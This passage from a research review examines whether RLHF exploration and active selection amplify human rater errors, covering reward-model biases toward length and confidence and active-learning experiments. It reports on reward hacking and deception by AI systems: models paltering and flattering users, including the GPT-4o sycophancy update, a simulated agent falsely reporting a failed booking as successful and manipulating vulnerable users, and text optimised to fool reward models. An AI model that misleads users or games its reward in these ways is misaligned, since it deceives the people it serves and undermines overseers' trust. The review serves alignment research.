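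An evaluator who has three minutes for a 5,000-token passage falls somewhere between that judge and one who can check everything. The evaluator could in principle find the gap, but doing so takes more than three minutes.

How easily people could check the outputs is still only a possible cause. To isolate it, researchers would have to show people the same outputs with different amounts of time or evidence, and neither team did. The control trained on correctness used a different reward, and the rerun changed the model, its instructions and the information given to the reward model all at once.

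*RLHS* (2025) changes what evaluators know before they give feedback. In its three consultancy tasks, evaluators rated advice after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it. Models trained on these ratings were more useful than models trained on immediate reactions, both in simulations and in experiments with people, and user satisfaction stayed high. Users can more easily tell whether a recommendation is good once they see its consequences. The method is less suited to advice whose effects unfold through many stages over a long time.

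*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the effects of training on evaluator satisfaction without such help. After preference training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also made more unverified claims and paltered more, which means it misled people with literally true statements. Much as in the reading experiment, ratings rose while the model's statements became less reliable.

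Optimistic exploration would make this worse only if the answers with uncertain scores were harder to check than the others. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues measured that uncertainty. As a first test, researchers could train several reward models, use them to score the outputs that people have already judged, and see whether people erred more often where the models' scores differed more.

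### Advice that people cannot check

More recent experiments have tested how well people can tell good AI advice from bad when they don't know the answer themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general facts. In a preliminary test, people answered only 47% of them correctly. In the main experiments, participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an AI adviser and then answered those five again. The adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition.

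When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-correct adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-correct adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Raters in preference training also normally don't find out whether their choices were right.

Trust depended on how much participants already knew. In the first experiment, the final conversation was about a question on which their initial confidence was low, averaging 21%. The adviser persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Even an adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, with participants receiving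 feedback each time, persuaded 61% of them on this question, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching.

These results support the idea that people misjudge answers they can't check, but they don't show that people prefer false answers. Participants tended to accept whichever side the adviser argued. If both answers in a query are argued equally well, that tendency could cancel out and leave random label error. It becomes a bias toward the wrong answer when that answer is argued more persuasively, as happens after training that rewards persuasive arguments regardless of truth.

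The researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, to persuade and allowed it to lie, so the experiment shows what people will accept from such a model but doesn't show that preference training produces one. The participants were undergraduates, and the researchers chose questions that people tend to be unsure about.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate even when it relies on facts. The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies was to concentrate on information and evidence. But in one of the studies, only 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 70% otherwise. Additional training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results show that accuracy can fall when developers select for persuasion, but the studies measured changes in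 political attitudes, so they provide little evidence about how often a rater would mistake a false answer for a true one.

### Training on users' own feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say that it has led to misleading behavior in deployed products, but those products were trained on feedback from ordinary users. Unlike paid annotators, who work from instructions and have no personal stake in the answer, users rate responses to their own questions, often about themselves.

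The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

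User feedback can be a useful signal and still tip the total score toward flattery. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If user feedback gets 30% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.25 points, but at 50% the flattering answer leads by the same margin.

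The tests before release also missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

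This is strong evidence that feedback from real people can push a widely used model in a harmful direction. It is weaker evidence that the cause was people's inability to check the answers, because a user who enjoys flattery may recognize it and approve of it anyway. OpenAI also doesn't mention exploration in its account, and none of the causes it lists depends on a method that seeks uncertain answers.

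Williams, Micah Carroll (also a co-author of the critique) and colleagues had already produced more extreme behavior in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error, and the user could not see the attempt. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to recognize users who were open to manipulation and encourage their harmful wishes, even when they made up only 2% of users, while it treated the others appropriately.

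The person giving feedback in the booking task could not check the outcome, so more time or evidence would help them judge it. It would not necessarily help users in the therapy task, who rewarded bad advice even though they could read everything the model wrote.

Williams and colleagues also expect stronger training methods, "especially with better exploration", to make manipulation more effective, which is close to the claim about optimistic exploration. They did not test this. Their own method explored only by random sampling from a model with safety training, and to their surprise it found harmful strategies within a few rounds. Better exploration was therefore not needed to find such strategies in these tasks, though it might find them sooner or find worse ones.

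## Length and confident tone: is the reward model uncertain where raters err?

Optimistic exploration sends raters more of the answers they misjudge only if the reward model is uncertain about those answers. Length and a confident tone are good test cases because either can win approval without improving an answer, and both are so common in training data that a reward model may already predict how raters respond to them.

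### Length can be a bias, a taste or a merit

The link between length and reward is well established. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences scored 4,000 outputs, and its scores rose strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer in a pair was preferred, and treated anything above 50% as a sign of length bias. Few of the methods they tried weakened the reward model's preference for length without reducing its accuracy, because length helped it predict the labels. On one dataset, balancing the pairs by length weakened the link while accuracy stayed above chance, so reward models can learn other features too.

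A preference for length is not always a mistake, since a longer answer can include a step or a caveat that the shorter one lacks, and tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the disagreements that the researchers classified, while factual errors and similar faults were a factor in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the answers used 356 words and 53 words to discuss whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Preferring either one isn't an error, and more labels wouldn't end the disagreement, so it counts as irreducible noise.

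Other labels do look wrong. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched for them in a public dataset of human choices. Their method estimates how much each training label increases the reward model's error on a small trusted set of pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and short. People then rechecked the 100 labels with the largest estimated increase and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The recheck is only a second opinion, but the gap suggests that favoring longer answers leads raters to make some real labeling mistakes.

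Haste can lead raters to rely on superficial cues. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and produced a model that just copied the articles' opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, which they said had led raters to treat copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

There is less evidence about confident tone. In a 2023 experiment by Hosking and co-workers, people noticed fewer factual errors in text written more assertively. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators approved better-argued wrong answers.

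### Correcting for length can produce overconfidence

A developer who knows about length bias can reduce the reward for longer answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the researchers attribute the change to the penalty and not to preference training itself.

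It may seem odd that ordinary training left confidence alone if the reward model favored it. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points per unit of length and 1 point per unit of confidence. In the starting model's answers, the two traits have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more caveats. If both traits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, training moves their averages by:

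length: 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

confidence: 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

If the developer removes the reward for length, the shifts become −0.5 for length and 1 for confidence. Answers get shorter and more assertive, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

Ordinary tests would miss this, because scores on a fixed set of test answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure to another trait or lowers the true quality of the model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is true even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer, since the trained model writes different answers from those in the test. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

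### A common bias leaves little uncertainty

These biases are a problem for preference training but may have little to do with exploration. If most raters share a bias, it appears throughout the labels, and the reward model learns it precisely. The exploration bonus for the favored trait is then small, and ordinary reward maximization drives the model toward that trait.

The style that raters choose 53% of the time has a fitted advantage of 0.12, which multiplies its odds by about 400 at β = 0.02. After 10,000 labels, that advantage is uncertain by only about 0.02, and an optimistic bonus of that size multiplies the odds by less than 3.

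Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward fitted to exactly known choice probabilities. It still tilts toward agreement, even though no epistemic uncertainty remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a similar result for ensembles. Averaging reward models limits reward hacking when their errors are unbiased, but when the models share a bias, a larger ensemble converges on the policy that is best under the biased average reward.

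Reward models can confidently contradict an isolated labeling mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same choices in different orders. For one apparently mislabeled pair, the models scored the rejected answer 5.86 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. They could do this because the label conflicted with what they had learned from the other labels, but a bias that recurs in thousands of labels is part of what they learn.

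The same experiment shows that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. Another pair was almost an exact tie, with an average gap of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. A rule based on disagreement about scores would select the apparently mislabeled pair over the tie, but infomax would select the tie because it uses disagreement about the rater's choice. One standard deviation either way moves the forecast for the tie between about 45% and 55%, and the forecast for the mislabeled pair only between 0.1% and 0.6%.

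### Ensembles that agree on the same errors

Only experiments can show whether real ensembles become uncertain about the answers that training favors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs but disagreed about optimized answers. Two reward models with different pretraining gave their top score to different outputs, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Disagreement also tended to grow as training moved the language model away from its starting point. This is good evidence that training leads to answers with uncertain scores, as the claim about exploration requires.

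Ensembles also improved the results. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many Reddit summaries, the picks of an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. A still larger reward model judged which summary was better.

But the ensembles did not prevent the five changes in the next table, because all their members rewarded them.

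| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Share containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the source text doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter | Not applicable |
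| News summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers | Not applicable |

The news summaries have no entry in the last column because their reward models learned from labels for factual consistency, not from preferences.

Length and copying fit the objection well, since training amplified a slight preference that was already in the labels. Lists don't fit it, because preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to contain them. The error seems to have come from the reward models rather than from a general preference for lists among raters. A bonus based on disagreement between the reward models would do little to correct it. In online training the bonus might not be needed, because once half of the outputs contain lists, raters will see plenty of them under passive exploration.

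Eisenstein and colleagues say the failure occurs because ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They expect the same weakness in other uncertainty estimates that ignore distance from the training data. The bonuses in DEPO and COPO depend on how much similar data exists, so they might flag answers as uncertain when an ensemble doesn't, but neither has been tested for this.

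### Confidently wrong, by whose standard?

*RewardUQ*, a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, gives each answer's score an interval and counts a prediction as confident when the two answers' intervals don't overlap. A confident prediction is an error if the higher-scoring answer isn't the one labeled as preferred. A good reward model makes many confident predictions that are correct and few that are wrong.

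In the worked example, before any labels on the pair, the plain answer's interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and the persuasive one's from −0.3 to 1.3. The plain answer has the higher average score, so the prediction is correct, but the intervals overlap, so it isn't confident. After 100 labels from the rater with a bias of 1.5, the persuasive answer's interval runs from 1.0 to 1.4, and the prediction is now confident but wrong.

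If the test labels come from the same biased rater, the result is reversed. The first prediction counts as unconfident and wrong and the second as confident and correct, so the test shows an improvement.

Calibration has the same limit. A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one answer a 62% chance of winning, that answer wins 62% of the time. A forecast of 62% for the persuasive answer would therefore be perfectly calibrated.

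The comparison trained four common methods on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs and evaluated them on a public benchmark. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Two of the methods worked much better on top of a model already tuned to score answers. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident. In two models examined in detail, forecasts differed from actual frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The researchers deliberately excluded training loops, so the study doesn't show which method would choose the best queries.

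### Nonsense that scores well

Reward models make some errors that human raters would not. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce text that a leading reward model would score highly. Any reader would recognize the resulting text as nonsense, yet it outscored an answer from GPT-5 on nearly every prompt. Random nonsense received low scores, so unfamiliar text does not score well by default, and it took optimization to find the nonsense that did.

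A rater would reject this text at a glance. If the reward model's uncertainty about it were high, an optimistic method would send it to a rater and the label would correct the score, as in the classic defense of optimism. The experiment used one reward model at a time and didn't measure uncertainty, so we don't know whether an ensemble would show high uncertainty about such text.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues describe an earlier attack that searched for readable answers that one reward model scored highly and others did not. The attack shows that disagreement between reward models can reveal bad answers with high scores. But because it looked only for answers that caused disagreement, we can't use its success to estimate how many bad answers every reward model overrates.

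### Persuasion that the labels have not covered

Defenders of the claim can accept this about familiar biases but point to new ones. If a language model finds a form of persuasion that is absent from the data, the reward model has no labels showing how raters respond to it. The reward model can then be uncertain about outputs that use this persuasion, and raters can misjudge those same outputs.

For a new style with only 10 labels, by contrast, the uncertainty in the 0.12 advantage is about 0.63, roughly five times the advantage. An optimistic rule would favor the style mainly because little is known about it.

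Exploration would also speed up the harm. In the worked example, about 20 labels were enough to make even a pessimistic learner choose the wrong answer. Suppose 1% of answers to similar prompts use the new style, and raters compare two answers per query. They will have compared the new style with the usual one 20 times after about 1,000 queries. If a bonus raises the new style's share to 10%, they will reach 20 comparisons after only about 110 queries. By then the reward model has little uncertainty about the style, so the bonus fades and ordinary reward maximization takes over. Optimism therefore matters most for styles so rare that passive exploration would hardly ever find them.

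This reply is weak because it assumes that a new form of persuasion will be unfamiliar to the reward model. An invented statistic or quotation may mislead raters in a new way, but the sentence around it can be fluent, specific and well organized, like many in the reward model's training data. The reward model may then give the answer a high score with little uncertainty. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues support both possibilities, since disagreement grew during training but did not reveal the worst habits.

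### The closest measurements

No published study appears to measure reward-model uncertainty, answer length and the accuracy of human raters on the same answers, but several experiments measure some of these.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests whether disagreement among five preference models predicts error. The models learned from different sets of prompts, and an artificial judge supplied all the labels. The ensemble matched the judge 92.0% of the time on the tenth of test pairs where the models disagreed least, and this rate fell steadily to 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. The relationship was much weaker in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, where the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36.

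The closeness of the pairs may explain part of the newer result. A given difference in score gap changes the forecast most near 50%, where the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest. If reward models' estimates of the gap range from -0.5 to 0.5, their forecasts run from 38% to 62%. If the estimates range from 2.5 to 3.5, the forecasts run only from 92% to 97%. Reward models therefore tend to disagree more on close pairs, which are also easier to get wrong. Both studies count any mismatch with the judge as an error, without checking whether the judge was right.

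The experiment by Min and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question. Before testing real labels, they planted biased ones in a training set of 15,000 pairs. In one test they changed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another they changed 4.17% to favor flattering or overly agreeable ones. They then measured how often different scores ranked a planted label as more suspicious than an untouched one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores based on the reward model's uncertainty reached only about 0.6, while the method that used a trusted set reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy.

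The reward model was only slightly more uncertain where the bias had changed the label. This supports the objection, but the reward model had already trained on the planted labels, whereas exploration measures uncertainty before collecting a label. The uncertainty scores also came from a single model's forecasts, so they mixed epistemic uncertainty with noise.

How hard an answer is to check may not be a good guide to disagreement either. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten reward models trained under identical conditions. They disagreed strongly on some pairs and little on others, but their preferences were much more consistent on reasoning problems than on other prompts. Answers to reasoning problems are likely to take effort to check, so if that effort always caused disagreement, the models would probably have disagreed more on them.

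Two studies examine length and uncertainty in the model that writes the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions with answers of one to three tokens and told them to be concise. Wordy replies were less accurate, by 27.6 percentage points on one set of questions about research papers, and the models were less certain when they gave them. However, any reply of more than three tokens counted as wordy, a threshold far below the length of the answers raters usually compare. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, note that wrong answers in reasoning tasks are often longer, and that many uncertainty estimates owe part of their success to length. Since a language model can be unsure of an answer that a reward model confidently scores highly, neither study settles whether reward models are uncertain where raters err. But they show that any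 test of this has to control for length.

### What a direct test would report

A direct test would use pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. Raters would compare the answers under normal time limits, and an ensemble not trained on those pairs would estimate the reward model's uncertainty. The test must separate pairs in which the correct answer is longer from those in which it is shorter, because guessing raises the error rate in both groups, while a bias toward length raises it only where the correct answer is shorter and may lower it in the other group.

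The next table uses invented numbers to show three possible outcomes. Each cell gives the raters' error rate when the correct answer is longer, followed by the rate when it is shorter.

| Uncertainty of the reward models | Raters' bias is worst on uncertain pairs | Raters' bias is worst on familiar pairs | Raters guess on uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% / 15% | 10% / 45% | 10% / 10% |
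| Medium | 15% / 30% | 15% / 35% | 25% / 25% |
| High | 15% / 55% | 20% / 25% | 40% / 40% |

The first pattern would support the second and third steps of the claim, because raters would make more mistakes on uncertain pairs and those mistakes would favor the longer answer. At 55%, raters would prefer the wrong answer more often than not, so more labels would make that preference look more certain. The second pattern would support the objection, since exploration would steer raters away from the pairs they judge worst. Under the third pattern, exploration would waste labels but would not teach the model to prefer length.

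The same design would work for tone. Researchers could write two versions of each wrong answer, one assertive and one hedged, with the same content and nearly the same length. If raters accepted the assertive version more often, and the gap widened as the reward models' uncertainty rose, exploration would be sending raters the answers whose tone misleads them most.

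## Choosing uncertain items when the labeler makes mistakes

Active-learning researchers have often compared choosing uncertain items with choosing items at random, sometimes with labelers who make mistakes. These experiments offer evidence on whether people mislabel uncertain items more often, and whether a model trained on the resulting labels performs worse than one trained on randomly chosen items. Most of this work concerns classification, where each item has one correct label, so researchers can count the errors.

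### More wrong labels, or worse ones

Uncertainty sampling requests labels for the items closest to a classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probability. Those labels can move the boundary the most, but people may also find these items hard to label. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) distinguishes two ways this could backfire. The exposure hypothesis is that uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels than random sampling because it selects items that people often mislabel. The location hypothesis is that a wrong label does more damage near the boundary than elsewhere, so uncertainty sampling would suffer even if it collected no more wrong labels than random sampling.

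Uy used three public datasets, covering breast tumors (569 cases), banknotes (1,372) and signals from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope (19,020). In each run, Uy trained a simple linear classifier on 20 correct labels, then added five labels at a time until there were 120, retraining after every batch. Each batch was either the five items closest to the classifier's boundary or five chosen at random. Uy repeated each comparison 100 times.

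The labeler was a program that flipped some of the correct labels. In one version, every label had the same chance of flipping, between 2.5% and 30%. In the other, the average chance was the same, but it rose with the item's difficulty:

chance of a wrong label = average rate + slope × (item's difficulty − average difficulty)

Difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is highest where a separate model, trained on correct labels, assigns equal probability to the two classes. Uy set the slope so that the chance of an error always stayed below 45%. If the average error rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.2 (an invented figure), an item on the boundary gets a wrong label 42% of the time and a clear-cut item 2% of the time. If uncertainty sampling then picks items with an average difficulty of 0.6, about 26% of their labels will be wrong, compared with 10% for random sampling.

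With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three datasets. Uy averaged balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, over the run from 20 to 120 labels. The average gain was 1.77 percentage points on the tumor data, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC. In a longer run on the tumor data, the gain peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.27 points by 400.

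On the tumor data, errors concentrated near the boundary reduced this advantage more than evenly spread errors did. The extra loss was between 0.84 and 1.26 points at six of the eight error rates. Uy found no such difference on the other two datasets. Averaged over the run, uncertainty sampling stayed ahead on every dataset even with 30% errors, the highest rate tested. At that rate, however, its lead on the tumor data had disappeared by the last label.

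To test the location hypothesis, Uy measured the share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling collected when errors clustered near the boundary, then reran it with errors spread evenly at that higher rate. In the example above, this means flipping 26% of labels regardless of difficulty. The clustered errors did not reliably do more harm on any dataset, as they should have if location mattered. On MAGIC they did less harm at two error rates, by 1.38 and 1.89 points. A wrong label on a clear-cut case may pull the boundary further than one on a borderline case, but Uy did not test this or any other explanation.

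These simulated labelers resemble raters who guess on difficult items. Their chance of error is always below 45%, so the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one (in the worked example's terms, the bias never exceeds the gap), and enough labels would reveal it.

On MAGIC, with 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but made the classifier worse at ranking the most promising cases. When Uy allowed the classifier to accept only 10% of background signals by mistake, the share of genuine gamma rays it found was 9.23 points lower than for the classifier trained on random items. Preference training depends on that part of the ranking because it pushes a language model toward the highest-scoring answers. A selection rule could therefore improve a reward model's average accuracy and still lead to a worse language model.

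### Labelers who repeat their mistakes

Uncertainty sampling does worse when the labeler gets certain hard items wrong every time. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, simulated labelers of varying skill. In their simpler version, a labeler with accuracy a gives a wrong label whenever:

entropy × (1 − a) ≥ 0.2

Entropy here measures the classifier's uncertainty about the item. A labeler with 60% accuracy therefore mislabels every two-class item on which the classifier is less than 80% sure and labels the rest correctly.

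When Ahadi and colleagues assigned labelers to items at random, random selection of items beat selection by entropy on four of five datasets. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right. Random selection scored 0.904 on spam detection, against 0.879 for selection by entropy, and 0.404 against 0.364 on heart disease. The exception was radar signals, where selection by entropy scored 0.915 and random selection 0.907. Under a harsher error rule, the spam scores fell to 0.230 for random selection and 0.143 for selection by entropy.

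Uy's labelers were right more often than not on every item, and uncertainty sampling kept its average advantage. The labelers in this study were always wrong on some items, and uncertainty sampling usually did worse than random selection. The condition on bias and gap would predict this contrast. But the two studies also used different data, classifiers and numbers of labels, so the comparison doesn't prove that the type of error caused the difference in results.

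People who label by a rule of thumb would also repeat their mistakes. In *Active learning with human heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) replaced the labeler with two simple models of human judgment. Tallying adds up the attributes for and against a label with equal weight. A fast-and-frugal tree checks a few attributes in order and stops at the first one that determines the label. On 15 datasets from health, marketing, transportation and other fields, active-learning methods did significantly worse with these labelers, and sometimes worse than random selection.

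A rater who judges answers by their length and layout would be following such a rule and would make the same mistake on every similar pair. This makes the experiment the closest parallel in classification to rater bias. However, Ravichandran and colleagues assumed that people label this way and did not test it.

### Do people err more where a model is unsure?

*Active Learning with Human-Like Noisy Oracle* (Du and Ling, 2010) is an early source for the idea that people struggle with the same items a model does. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, Du and Ling built this link into a simulated labeler, whose chance of error depended on how confidently a model trained on the correct labels could classify the item. The link was an assumption about people, and the success of an algorithm designed around it doesn't show that it is true. Ahadi and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as having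 shown that people make more errors on uncertain items.

Ahadi and colleagues add some evidence from real people. They used a dataset in which 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had sorted 700 music clips into ten genres. The average worker was right 73% of the time. Using 140 of the clips, they fitted a formula that predicts the chance of an error from the worker's accuracy and the classifier's uncertainty. Errors became more likely as uncertainty rose, as Du and Ling had assumed. Ahadi and colleagues did not check the formula against other clips, so it is unclear how strong the relationship is.

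They then compared selection methods on the remaining 560 clips. With labelers assigned at random, selection by entropy scored 0.671 and random selection 0.650. The workers appear to have made more mistakes on uncertain clips, yet choosing those clips still helped. This supports the second step of the claim. It also counts against the fourth, but only weakly, because workers had labeled fewer than 10% of the possible worker-clip pairs and the fitted formula supplied most of the labels.

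Human errors can also cluster among similar items. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) describes how images that are hard to label tend to resemble one another. Its method returns to a group of similar images if a label from that group looks wrong. The paper tests the method on CIFAR100N, a set of small photographs that people mislabeled 40.2% of the time. A version that returned less readily when the estimated error rate was high did slightly better there than one that ignored the error rate.

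When Shafir and colleagues query a group of images again, they ask about a different image, because they expect an annotator to repeat an error on the same image. If raters also repeat their errors when comparing pairs of answers, asking the same person again would increase confidence in the wrong label without correcting it.

None of these studies measured how people judge long answers. People can recognize a genre or an object in seconds but may need many minutes to check an argument, so model uncertainty could relate to human error quite differently in preference data.

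### When the labels are right and selection still fails

Active selection can perform poorly for reasons other than labeler mistakes. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four sets of questions about images. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and in some cases did worse. The labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers considered errors in them too rare to explain the failure.

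They traced the problem to groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required reading text in the image, such as the first word on a car, and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. Others had several correct answers, such as what was on a shelf holding many objects. In one of the main datasets, 25–30% of the questions were of these kinds. Because the models remained unsure about them, the selection methods kept choosing more of them.

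Karamcheti and colleagues then removed half of the available questions, mostly the unlearnable ones. After this, active selection needed, at best, a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The benefit was smaller when they removed a quarter of the questions, and smaller still when they removed a tenth.

One of the eight methods, BALD, selects examples on which variants of the same model disagree, much as infomax does. In theory, this should keep it from selecting examples that are uncertain only because of noise that no label can remove, but the variants kept disagreeing about questions that none of them could learn. A small reward model might have the same problem with mathematical proofs that it can't follow. It would remain uncertain about them, exploration would keep sending them to raters, and the labels would be wasted even if they were all correct.

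### Active and random selection in language-model training

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used online DPO, with three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 as judges in place of human raters. The judge that labeled the pairs also determined how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. As a separate check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

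This check revealed severe failures. Under the weakest judge, a small reward model based on DeBERTa, the trained models often had win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When asked what naphthalene does, one of them replied with a claim about an election. Under Beaver, a reward model focused on safety, one Gemma model's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, after 500 updates, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. Empty answers can't be harmful, which may be why Beaver scored them higher. Human raters would notice such crude failures immediately, unlike the persuasive errors at issue here.

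The next table gives results from six of the settings, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
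| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

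Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, whereas infomax had saved many labels with a simulated rater. With the three GPT-5 judges and the 7-billion-parameter model, active selection did worse, with win rates of 49% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% for random selection. The model had therefore hardly improved under active selection. Active selection also took 181 seconds to select pairs and update the model in each cycle, about 20 times as long as random selection's 9 seconds. The extra computing might still cost less than paying human raters, but it would save money only if active selection reduced the number of labels needed.

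The harmlessness results contradict the idea that active selection amplifies a judge's errors. For Gemma-2B under Beaver, random selection lost 9.55 ± 15.90 points of benchmark accuracy, while active selection gained 0.06 ± 0.36. The large spread suggests that one run collapsed and the others did not. For instance, two runs that each lost 0.4 points and one that lost 27.9 would give the same average and spread. One collapse in three runs, compared with none in three, is weak evidence. The difference for Qwen3-1.7B under DeBERTa is smaller but more convincing because the runs gave similar results. Random selection lost 5.33 ± 1.50 points and active selection lost 2.07 ± 0.87, and their win rates were nearly equal.

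On the instruction-following task, active selection sometimes failed where random selection did not. Under DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.42 points with active selection, again with a very large spread, but gained 1.11 with random selection. Under Skywork, a stronger reward model, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either kind of selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might make training more stable in fragile settings, but these results show that it does not do so reliably.

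### Why this is an indirect test of exploration

The active method in this study doesn't look for the most doubtful pairs. It begins by choosing prompts for which the model's own answers have high entropy, which it estimates as:

entropy ≈ −(average log-probability of the model's answers)

This measures how varied the model's wording is, which doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about quality. As written, the formula also uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so it favors prompts that call for long answers.

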